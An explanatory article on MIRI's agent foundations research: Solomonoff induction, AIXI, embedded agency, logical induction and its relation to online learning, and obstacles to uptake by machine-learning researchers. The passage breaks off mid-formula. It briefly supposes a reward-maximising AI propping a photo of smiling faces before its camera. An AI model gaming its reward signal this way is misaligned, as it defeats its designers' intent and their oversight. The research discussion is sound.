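# Making MIRI's agent foundations research understandable to machine-learning researchers, and the obstacles to collaboration

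## Agent foundations research and machine-learning practice

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals well, aimed at making advanced AI safe. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, between 2013 and 2024. During those years, machine learning, which fits programs to data instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, became the dominant way of building AI systems. Few machine-learning researchers took up MIRI's ideas. The two communities start from different questions and accept different kinds of answers.

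### MIRI and highly reliable agent design

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to hasten smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research moved to that problem. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to foundational mathematics. It now works mainly on policy and public communication. Its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024, after the leaders who had sponsored it grew pessimistic about significant results arriving in time (MIRI, 2024).

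*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the research programme as three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its designers give it, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. MIRI calls work on the first question "highly reliable agent design", and it forms the core of agent foundations. This work aims for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide, leaving efficiency aside.

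Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment from 2002 to argue that building and testing systems is not enough. A genetic algorithm (a search that varies and selects candidate designs) was set to design an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have shown this solution. They argue that a powerful system will find similar shortcuts outside the test setting, so its designers also need a formal understanding of why it should behave well there. The example supports their worry about testing better than it supports their call for formal understanding, since a proof about the simplified circuit would not have covered the radio either. They would presumably reply that the theory has to cover an agent in the physical world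 from the start, and much of the agenda tries to do this.

MIRI's agent foundations researchers split formal understanding into knowing precisely what problem a system has to solve and knowing why a particular practical system will solve it. Work on the practical system has to wait until someone can build it, but work on the problem can begin at once. They use computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the description defines the ideal play that a practical program has to approximate. Chess has fixed and known rules, however, and the researchers had to find out whether anyone can state an ideal for general reasoning so compactly.

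Advocates of agent foundations research have not always agreed on how its success would help. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) collected published and informal arguments for the research and sorted them into four cases. The most modest is that the research adds some understanding relevant to safety. A stronger case, which MIRI staff call deconfusion, is that nobody can align advanced AI while basic notions such as agency remain muddled. The other two cases are more exact versions of deconfusion. One is that the theory will let people build at least one safe system from scratch, and the other is that it will let them predict the behaviour of any system, even one whose workings nobody understands. The difference matters to people who work on neural networks, because a theory for building one particular safe system might not apply to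 neural networks. Rice and Manheim found that proponents had sometimes used several of the cases or left it unclear which one they meant.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

MIRI's researchers took as their starting point two idealised designs for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting a string of bits. The predictor starts with every computer program that could be printing the string and gives each program of ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a 10-bit program starts with about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one. After each new bit, the predictor discards every program that would have printed a different bit. The probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*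 (Soares, 2015) recounts Solomonoff's 1978 proof that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some computable probability distribution generates the bits.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions and rewards. At step k it picks the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

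The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds the weights of all programs q that, run on the universal computer U with the actions a as input, output the observations o and rewards r. The bracket totals the rewards from now until a horizon m. The alternating sums and maxima work back from the horizon. At each step, the sum averages over what the environment might return, and the maximum selects the best action.

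No computer can run either procedure exactly, but MIRI accepted that an ideal can guide design without being practical. It objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. AIXI sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through a channel for observations and a channel for actions. Soares shows what this leaves out with a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. One action yields a single prize. Another cracks the box and yields all ten, but finding it takes a lot of computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent runs hot. The agent's payoff depends on the heat its computation produces as well as on its final choice, and AIXI's framework cannot represent this dependence.

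Rewards cause a separate problem because AIXI receives them as part of its observations. Soares imagines an agent that earns reward only when its video feed shows smiling human faces. A sufficiently capable reward-maximiser would probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there.

### Four problem areas

Soares and Fallenstein divided highly reliable agent design into four topics, each of which removes a convenient assumption from the standard theory.

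Research on world models and induction examines how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Suppose engineers make Solomonoff induction practical by considering only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps between one output bit and the next. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than t steps. Any program that models the predictor's world must also carry out the predictor's computation, so it too takes more than t steps and is excluded. Soares points out that the predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence.

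In decision theory, an agent compares what would happen under each available action, but a deterministic agent takes only one of them, so it is difficult to define what would happen under the others. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their example, the opponent is an exact copy of the agent. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's own, so it recommends defection. But the two programs must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint defection, and cooperation is better. Accounting for this logical link is hard because it is unclear what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match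 the agent's choice only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth is determined by logic but takes too much computation to work out. Consider a box containing a complex machine of chutes and levers that drops a ball through one of two exits. Ordinary probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of their beliefs, so anyone who knows the machine must also know which exit the ball takes. A real reasoner can have the full blueprint and still be unsure. What probability should it assign to the left-hand exit, and by what rules should it update that probability as it computes further?

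The last topic is how an agent can reason about agents that are similar to it or smarter, which MIRI calls Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. A program deciding whether to hand control to a smarter successor cannot check in advance everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. If both rely on the same system of formal proof, the natural way to justify that trust is to prove the system sound. The program cannot do this within the system, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system of sufficient strength cannot prove its own consistency. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. They concede that it may look like an artefact of formal logic, but reply that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic versions of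 logic.

### Embedded agency

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) restated these topics as parts of one problem. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and smaller than it. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees a screen, presses buttons, can hold the entire game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean boundary through which inputs and outputs pass, her mind is too small for a full model of her surroundings, she can alter her own thinking, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy.

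"Embedded Agency" keeps decision theory and world models as subproblems from MIRI's earlier agenda, but treats logical uncertainty as part of world models. It includes an agent's trust in its successor under a wider topic, robust delegation. It also adds subsystem alignment, the task of keeping an agent's own parts, such as a search process it has started, from working against the agent.

MIRI's five-and-ten problem shows most clearly how strange embedding can be. An agent that knows its own source code can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and it keeps the one it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. This seemingly safe design runs into trouble with the statement P: "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take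 the ten I get 0".

Suppose P had a proof. With enough time, the agent would find it and take the five dollars. P would then be true, since its first half holds and its second half has a condition that is never met, which makes that half true in classical logic. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove this can also prove P, or in symbols □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". A proof of P therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the five. Further learning does not correct the error, because taking the five makes P true.

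### How machine-learning research works

A machine-learning researcher usually starts with a task and a collection of examples. The researcher chooses an architecture, which is a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss, which measures how far the function's outputs are from the target. An optimisation procedure then changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss. The result is a trained network, a neural network whose behaviour comes from optimisation on data and not from code written line by line. Its makers can read every parameter and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

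Machine-learning researchers test a new method by running it on a benchmark, a shared set of problems with an agreed way of scoring, and comparing its score with those of earlier methods. Careful researchers repeat the runs with different random starting points and remove the method's components one at a time to see which of them matter. The results go into a conference paper of about ten pages, which a handful of reviewers judge within a few months. Other groups can often rerun the code within weeks. Benchmarks give strangers a quick way to settle whether one method beats another, although they have familiar weaknesses, such as test problems leaking into training data.

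Theorems have a place in this world as well. Learning theory, the mathematical branch of the field, proves what a learner can achieve under stated assumptions. A textbook result concerns a learner that picks one of N candidate predictors after seeing n examples, all drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's error rate on the sample lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

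of its true error rate. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.3 percentage points. Online learning, another branch, drops the assumption about where the data come from. The learner predicts step by step, and the theory compares it with the best of a set of predictors. With ten predictors and errors scored between 0 and 1, a standard weighting scheme ends 10,000 steps at most about 107 points behind the best of them, even if an adversary picks the data.

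Theorems and practice also diverge in learning theory. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, counting every possible setting as a candidate, the formula above allows a gap of about 33 with the same 10,000 examples. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is true but useless. Theorists have sharper tools for such cases, but machine-learning conferences regularly accept idealised theorems, provided they concern a learner and data of a kind that readers already study. It would therefore be misleading to describe the divide between MIRI and machine learning as one between mathematicians and experimenters.

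### What counts as an answer

Take one question that both communities care about: will this system's confidence be reliable?

For someone who trains networks, this is a question about calibration. About 90% of the answers that a network gives with 90% confidence should be right. The researcher collects predictions on data not used in training, groups them by stated confidence and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Suppose that 600 predictions average 90% confidence and 75% of them are right, while 400 average 60% and 58% are right. The weighted average gap is 9.8 percentage points. A method that achieves a smaller gap than earlier methods on several datasets, without hurting accuracy, is a publishable answer. The result holds for data like the test data. Calibration often gets worse on different kinds of inputs, and the measurement doesn't show by how much.

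A learning theorist would accept a theorem, such as a bound on the difference between the measured gap and the true gap for a given number of examples, or a proof that a forecasting rule becomes calibrated in the long run on any sequence. Such rules exist if the forecaster is allowed to randomise.

Researchers in agent foundations first ask what reliable confidence means for a reasoner that must judge the consequences of its own plans, or the soundness of a successor unlike anything it has met, without similar cases whose answers are already known to test against. They would accept a definition of the ideal and a proof that some procedure meets it, however slow the procedure. MIRI's best-known result, the logical induction algorithm of 2016, is an answer of this type. They would also accept a proof that no procedure can meet the ideal. Soares and Fallenstein cite an example in which Hutter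 and colleagues had defined an attractive way of assigning initial probabilities to logical sentences, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computable method can approximate it.

A recent example comes from Hutter himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the most direct way of embedding AIXI, which is to let it predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They place this variant in about the simplest environment possible, one that returns each action to the agent as its next percept. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the variant's confidence in this pattern does not converge to certainty. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one lets it learn every deterministic environment of the kind they consider. They note that the proof of failure assumes an adversary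 picks the actions, and that the agent's own policy might never produce such a sequence. They also praise an earlier repair from MIRI, which uses a device called a reflective oracle to put the agent on the same level of computability as its environment, though that agent still needs unbounded computation.

The paper contains no dataset, trained network or comparison of scores. A learning theorist could still check the proofs and would find the adversary familiar. Judging whether the theorem matters for systems that people build is harder, because it requires a further argument that is not in the proofs.

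Research is legible when it is stated so that a competent researcher from another field can say what it claims, check it and judge whether it matters. Legibility differs from uptake, which is the use of an idea by researchers outside the group that produced it, as shown by citations, follow-up work or advocacy. Outsiders may understand a result perfectly and find no use for it, or they may adopt an idea in loose form without reading the mathematics behind it.

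Many failures of legibility come from a difference in ontology, the set of basic concepts in which a community states its problems. (MIRI's papers also use the word for the terms in which an AI system's goals or world model are written. Soares gives the example of a goal about diamonds, defined in terms of carbon atoms, in a system whose physics has no atoms at the most basic level.) Agent foundations researchers state problems in terms of agents, beliefs, goals, proofs and counterfactuals, while machine-learning researchers use architectures, losses, datasets and distributions. A shared word such as "goal" can hide this difference. In AIXI, the goal is an explicit term in the equation, the bracketed sum of rewards. The loss used to train a network is equally explicit, but the network may have no identifiable component that is its goal, and researchers would have to investigate whether it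 has a goal at all.

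## How logical induction looks to a machine-learning researcher

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published it in 2016. Much of its mathematics closely resembles that of online learning, so a learning theorist can restate a good part of it in familiar terms. Other parts are harder to restate because they concern a question that learning theorists do not usually ask.

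### A distant digit of pi

For someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi, 10% seems the right probability that it is a 7, because the ten digits turn up about equally often in the known part of pi. Ordinary probability theory rules out 10%, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016).

Call the claim φ. If φ is true, then it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Whenever A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. So φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0 and can't have probability 10% in either case.

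The argument depends on coherence, the requirement that probabilities respect every logical relation between statements. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked experts to review three MIRI papers, and one reviewer objected that not every probability distribution has to be coherent. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that a distribution can contain two unrelated variables labelled "φ" and "not φ", but replied that such a distribution does not help with reasoning about logic. The task is therefore to weaken coherence without abandoning it.

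Classifiers routinely put probabilities on settled facts, so a machine-learning researcher may still wonder what the difficulty is. A network can give "cat" a probability of 70% even when the pixels leave no doubt that the photograph shows one. Researchers can test such probabilities for calibration because the photographs come from a distribution, and nobody requires the network's answers to be logically consistent with one another. The digits of pi, however, aren't drawn from a distribution, and claims about them constrain one another through proofs that the reasoner may not have found.

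### Two partial solutions

MIRI first solved two halves of the problem separately. *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (MIRI, 2016) describes two abilities that a good reasoner should have. The first is noticing logical relations before it can prove them. For example, the probabilities it gives to a program outputting an odd number and to the same program outputting an even number should sum to at most 1, even if nobody has run the program. The second is noticing frequencies, so that it gives a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of pi being 7.

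*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) deals with logical relations. In it, a procedure M runs in rounds and in round n gives each sentence φ a probability M<sub>n</sub>(φ). Earlier work required only that these probabilities become coherent in the limit. A procedure can meet this requirement even if it gives a claim arbitrary probabilities until it has proved or refuted the claim, and such probabilities are useless for predicting computations that take too long to run.

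Inductive coherence adds a demand about sequences of sentences that a program can write out quickly, with the nth sentence ready in a time polynomial in n. Suppose that three such sequences φ, ψ and χ always form a provable partition, meaning that for each n exactly one of the three sentences is true. Then

$$M_n(\phi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n) \to 1.$$

The definition also requires the probability of a contradiction to go to 0, and requires M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) to converge when each φ<sub>n</sub> implies the next. If every φ<sub>n</sub> is a theorem, and ψ<sub>n</sub> and χ<sub>n</sub> are both a contradiction, then the last two terms go to 0, so M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) goes to 1. The procedure therefore comes to give high probability to the theorems about as fast as a program can write them down, even if the proofs grow longer at a superexponential rate.

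Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues' algorithm draws random programs and reads each program's output as a list of sentences. It keeps a list if it finds no contradiction with the sentences it has already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up among the kept sentences. In round n the algorithm uses 2<sup>n</sup> random strings of 2<sup>n</sup> bits each, so calculating the probability exactly by enumeration means covering 2<sup>1024</sup> possible draws by round 5. The researchers admit that they have no reason to expect the algorithm to give 10% probability to a particular value for a digit of pi. It discards lists that lead to contradictions, but it does not count how often similar claims have turned out true.

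Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) dealt with frequencies in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and stated the problem in machine-learning terms. A learner watches the results of small computations and predicts the results of larger ones. The larger computations take longer and longer to finish, so the delay between a prediction and its feedback grows without limit. The learner can consult a list of forecasters, each of which may predict only some of the outcomes. A forecaster is Bayes-optimal on a subsequence if it makes the best possible predictions there from the available observations. On every subsequence where some forecaster in the list is Bayes-optimal, the loss of their algorithm, EvOp, is guaranteed to converge to that forecaster's loss.

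EvOp does not account for logical relationships between claims. The probabilities it gives to "this computation will halt and output 1" and to the negation of that claim might not sum to 1. It evaluates forecasters by their track records, whereas the algorithm for inductive coherence evaluates whole sets of sentences by their consistency, and neither method helps with the other's task. MIRI reported that the two solutions were hard to reconcile. Soares later told the reviewers that neither algorithm was particularly interesting in its own right, and that the surprising part was the conflict between these simple methods.

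### How late feedback misleads a standard algorithm

Online learning already had a standard method for combining forecasters, called exponentially weighted averaging. If forecaster i has accumulated loss L<sub>i</sub> and currently predicts f<sub>i</sub>, the learner predicts

$$p = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i} f_i}{\sum_i e^{-\eta L_i}},$$

where η is a learning rate that sets how quickly a forecaster loses influence after errors. A reviewer asked why MIRI had not simply used this method. Soares answered that the paper contains an environment built to defeat it.

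In that environment, someone flips a fair coin and the forecasters predict the result once before seeing it. They then predict a second flip ten times before seeing the result, a third flip a hundred times, and so on. One forecaster always gives heads a probability of 50%, which is the best anyone can do. Of two "gamblers", one always gives heads 100% and the other always gives it 0%. The loss is squared error, so the 50% forecaster loses 0.25 per prediction and each gambler loses either 0 or 1.

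If η is 0.5 and the coins land heads, tails, heads, tails, then after the first coin the 50% forecaster has a weight of 0.88, the heads gambler 1 and the tails gambler 0.61. The weighted average for the second coin is therefore 58%, and the learner repeats this forecast ten times because no feedback arrives to change it.

| Coin | Predictions | Learner's probability of heads | Result | Total loss, always 50% | Total loss, heads gambler | Total loss, tails gambler | Total loss, learner |
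|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | heads | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 58% | tails | 2.75 | 10 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 100 | 15% | heads | 27.75 | 10 | 101 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 99.99% | tails | 277.75 | 1,010 | 101 | 1,075 |

Each coin outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so whichever gambler won the last coin has the lowest total loss. The learner then predicts with near certainty that the next coin will match the last. This strategy does worst on an alternating sequence, but it also does badly on average. A near-certain prediction about a fair coin has an expected loss of about 0.5, twice the loss from predicting 50%.

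If feedback were immediate, a standard theorem guarantees that this learner would stay within 2.2 points of the best of the three forecasters on any sequence of outcomes. With late feedback, it is about 974 points behind the tails gambler by the end of the fourth coin.

A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster, and the usual goal in online learning is for average regret per prediction to go to zero. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that no learner can achieve this here. If the learner's average prediction for a coin is 50% or lower and the coin lands heads, its regret relative to the heads gambler is at least 15% of the largest possible total loss. The same bound holds relative to the tails gambler if the average is 50% or higher and the coin lands tails. To avoid both cases, the learner would have to lean towards the correct side of every coin, and with fair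 coins it will almost surely fail infinitely often.

Weighting the loss on prediction n in proportion to 1/n gives each coin roughly equal weight and removes the gamblers' advantage, provided the number of predictions per coin doesn't grow too quickly. It fails when the kth coin requires 10 to the power 10<sup>k</sup> predictions, because the sum of 1/n over a coin's predictions grows with the logarithm of their number, and that logarithm grows tenfold from coin to coin.

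EvOp compares two forecasters only on a series of predictions, each made after the feedback on the one before. In the coin environment, this leaves one prediction per coin. On the four coins above, the 50% forecaster then has a loss of 1 and each gambler a loss of 2, so the right forecaster is ahead. But comparisons are very rare, and the twentieth coin is reached only after more than 10<sup>18</sup> predictions. The authors prove a general bound on the time to convergence and say that calling it "weak" is an understatement.

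Their negative result matters outside the artificial setting of coins. They give the example of a physics simulation in which many copies of one chaotic subsystem behave alike. A forecaster that makes extreme predictions about the subsystem could gain or lose on thousands of correlated outcomes before the first result came in.

### The logical induction criterion

Logical induction combines the two abilities by treating probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ pays one dollar if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%.

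The idea comes from an old argument for probability theory. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it, and coherent probabilities are the only ones that prevent it. But a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require protection only against bookmakers with limited computing power.

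The definition has three parts. A deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences, D<sub>n</sub> on day n. A market is a computable sequence of prices P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>, … that assigns every sentence a number between 0 and 1 each day. A trader T produces a rule T<sub>n</sub> each day that turns the prices so far into buy and sell orders. The trader is efficiently computable if it can write down T<sub>n</sub> in time polynomial in n.

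To value a trader's holdings while many sentences remain open, the definition uses plausible worlds. A world W assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D<sub>n</sub> true and respects "and", "or" and "not". Write PC(D<sub>n</sub>) for the set of these worlds. The possible values of the trader's net worth over all time are

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \in PC(D_n) \right\}.$$

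A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader risks a finite amount for unlimited gains. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof arrives on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in the worst plausible world the shares are worthless. From day 10 the shares are worth a dollar each in every plausible world. The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50, and after the proof arrives it rises by 50 cents a day without end, so the trader exploits the market.

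A trader can also profit from sentences that can never be proved or disproved. Suppose "φ or ψ" can be proved but neither φ nor ψ can. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world. The holdings are then worth at least 10 dollars, even though neither sentence's shares will ever pay out.

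### Constructing the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The proof builds one:

1. List programs for traders so that the list includes every efficiently computable trader.
2. Give each trader a budget and scale down its orders whenever they could cost more than it has left.
3. Combine the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day and giving later ones smaller weights so that the total stays finite.
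4. Each day, search for prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing in any world, with an allowance that halves every day.
5. Publish those prices and repeat.

The halving allowances keep the supertrader's total gain below one dollar. If a single trader exploited the market, its fixed share of the supertrader would eventually bring in more than a dollar, so no trader can exploit the market.

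The fourth step is the least obvious, because the orders and prices depend on each other. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Learning theorists use a closely related method called defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster picks a probability at which a continuous betting strategy cannot gain.

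An example with two traders shows how the construction resembles methods that machine-learning researchers already know. At price p, one trader orders 10(0.6 − p) shares of a sentence and the other orders 5(0.3 − p). At a price of 0.5, the first buys one share and the second sells one, so their orders cancel. That price is the average of their opinions, 0.6 and 0.3, weighted by 10 and 5. Traders that lose money have less left to bet with, just as forecasters that predict badly lose weight in exponentially weighted averaging.

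### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that researchers have wanted from a reasoner about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. The proofs generally show that if the algorithm's prices lacked the property, some trader could exploit them.

For instance, the price of each sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning they satisfy the laws of probability that caused the trouble with pi.

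Other results concern prices before the proofs are found. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs, and running it on input n takes far longer than n days. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1. If it dropped below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the program to finish, collect at least 10 cents of profit and start again. The trader holds only one share at a time, so its risk stays small. This result includes what "Inductive Coherence" achieved.

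Logical inductors also learn frequencies. If no method with the inductor's running time can predict the late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" goes to 10 cents. If the price stayed near 20 cents, a trader who sold these shares would make an average of about 10 cents per share.

Other results bear on the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a proof system is used to justify its own reliability. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor on day n gives a probability approaching 1 to the claim that the theory it reasons about has no proof of a contradiction up to length f(n). Full consistency, which rules out contradictions of every length, is a stronger claim. The theory cannot prove it, and its probability stays below 1 even in the limit. The inductor's probabilities for statements about its own current probabilities also become accurate, and it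 learns to treat its later probabilities as more reliable than its present ones.

The algorithm lacks five properties from the list. One is that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim as it sees more and more instances of it, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. The algorithm is also inefficient and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. "Logical Induction" leaves open how to reason from impossible suppositions and how a new theory should gain support from old evidence.

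### The missing time bounds

The theorems describe what happens eventually. For example, the price of a provable pattern goes to 1, but an engineer would want to know by which day it passes 0.95. Garrabrant and colleagues give only poor bounds on this and describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The criterion alone does not constrain the prices on any particular day. "Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Someone could replace the first 10<sup>100</sup> days of prices with zeros, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. By contrast, the 2.2-point guarantee for weighted averaging with immediate feedback holds after every prediction.

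When a reviewer complained about the running time of the algorithm for inductive coherence, Soares replied that MIRI's researchers were not looking for practical algorithms. They were starting from Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and working towards computable methods. For them, an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time counts as progress because it is at least computable. Learning theorists usually start from algorithms that already run, so they see the same algorithm as a step backwards.

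### Translation into online learning

Much of the vocabulary carries over directly.

| Logical induction | Online learning |
|---|---|
| price of a sentence | learner's prediction |
| trader | expert or forecaster |
| newly proved sentences | delayed feedback |
| trader's profit | learner's regret relative to the expert |
| no efficient trader exploits the market | no efficient expert outperforms the learner without limit |

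The link between profit and regret is exact for squared error. Let p be the price, q an expert's probability and x the outcome, 0 or 1. A trader who buys q − p shares earns

$$(q-p)(x-p) = \tfrac12\left[(p-x)^2 - (q-x)^2\right] + \tfrac12 (q-p)^2.$$

The bracket is the amount by which the learner's loss exceeds the expert's. The last term is never negative, so the trader's total profit is at least half the learner's regret. For example, if the price is 0.5, the expert's forecast is 0.9 and the sentence is true, the trader makes 20 cents and the regret is 0.24. If regret grows without limit and the trader's risk stays finite, the trader exploits the market.

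The finite-risk condition also explains why gamblers don't defeat logical induction. Suppose a trader buys one share of heads at 50 cents for every prediction in the coin environment. Even if the first three coins all land heads, its 111 shares have earned only $55.50 when the fourth coin puts $500 at risk. Its net worth in the worst plausible world is then −$444.50, and each later coin makes this worst case about ten times worse. Because its possible losses are unlimited, the trader cannot count as an exploiter, however lucky it has been. Logical induction thus guards against gamblers by counting open bets at their worst plausible value, rather than by ignoring most predictions as EvOp does.

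The translation into online learning fails for sentences that are never proved or disproved. Online learning scores a prediction against an outcome, so it can't score predictions about these sentences. Logical induction can still penalise prices on φ and ψ that add up to less than 1 once "φ or ψ" has a proof. Replacing the deductive process with a stream of labels would remove this part of the theory, which deals with logic.

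The learner also gets no description of each case, which a machine-learning system would normally receive. A reviewer of the delays paper asked why this contextual information was missing. In the setting Soares described, every possible program runs side by side and each result is reported as it arrives, for example that machine 37 has just halted with output 1. The learner has to find the predictable patterns from the machines' numbers, halting times and outputs. A learning theorist would normally make simplifying assumptions that remove much of this difficulty, but Soares argued that with most of them the problem would no longer correspond to the one MIRI cared about.

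Some of the distance between MIRI and machine-learning researchers was only a matter of presentation. Another criticism was that the delays paper reintroduced an existing framework in unclear notation. Soares accepted that the notation was needlessly unusual and wrote that "we aren't natives to this subfield". Better notation would have helped reviewers see sooner why exponentially weighted averaging fails, but it would not have given them a reason to care about delays that grow forever, since EvOp's guarantee in that setting requires a perfect forecaster and sets no useful deadline.

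### Later work

The most direct extension applies the approach to decisions as well as beliefs. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer study agents that face a sequence of decision problems, such as bets on remote digits of pi or games against other agents. Their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follows those that yield the rewards they predict. Through Demski, the extension came partly from within MIRI's circle.

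MIRI's researchers had also tried a shorter presentation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the market criterion in one paragraph and presents the main properties as its consequences. Both this paper and the one on decisions appeared at a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge, whose audience includes logicians and economists as well as computer scientists.

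The label "logical uncertainty" may not have caught on in complexity theory. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), an online archive of research reports, has a keyword page for the term, *Reports tagged with logical uncertainty*, which lists only the 2016 paper. This is weak evidence about the idea itself, because related work can appear under other keywords.

Learning theorists have continued to study unbounded delays for their own purposes. In *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020), a single learner handles them by adjusting its learning rate to the delays it has observed. This is more flexible than fixing a rate in advance for one environment, which Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had rejected as ad hoc.

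Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, study a learner that chooses among K actions over T rounds and sees only the losses of the actions it takes. For delays that vary but stay bounded, they prove a regret bound of order

$$\sqrt{(KT + D)\ln K},$$

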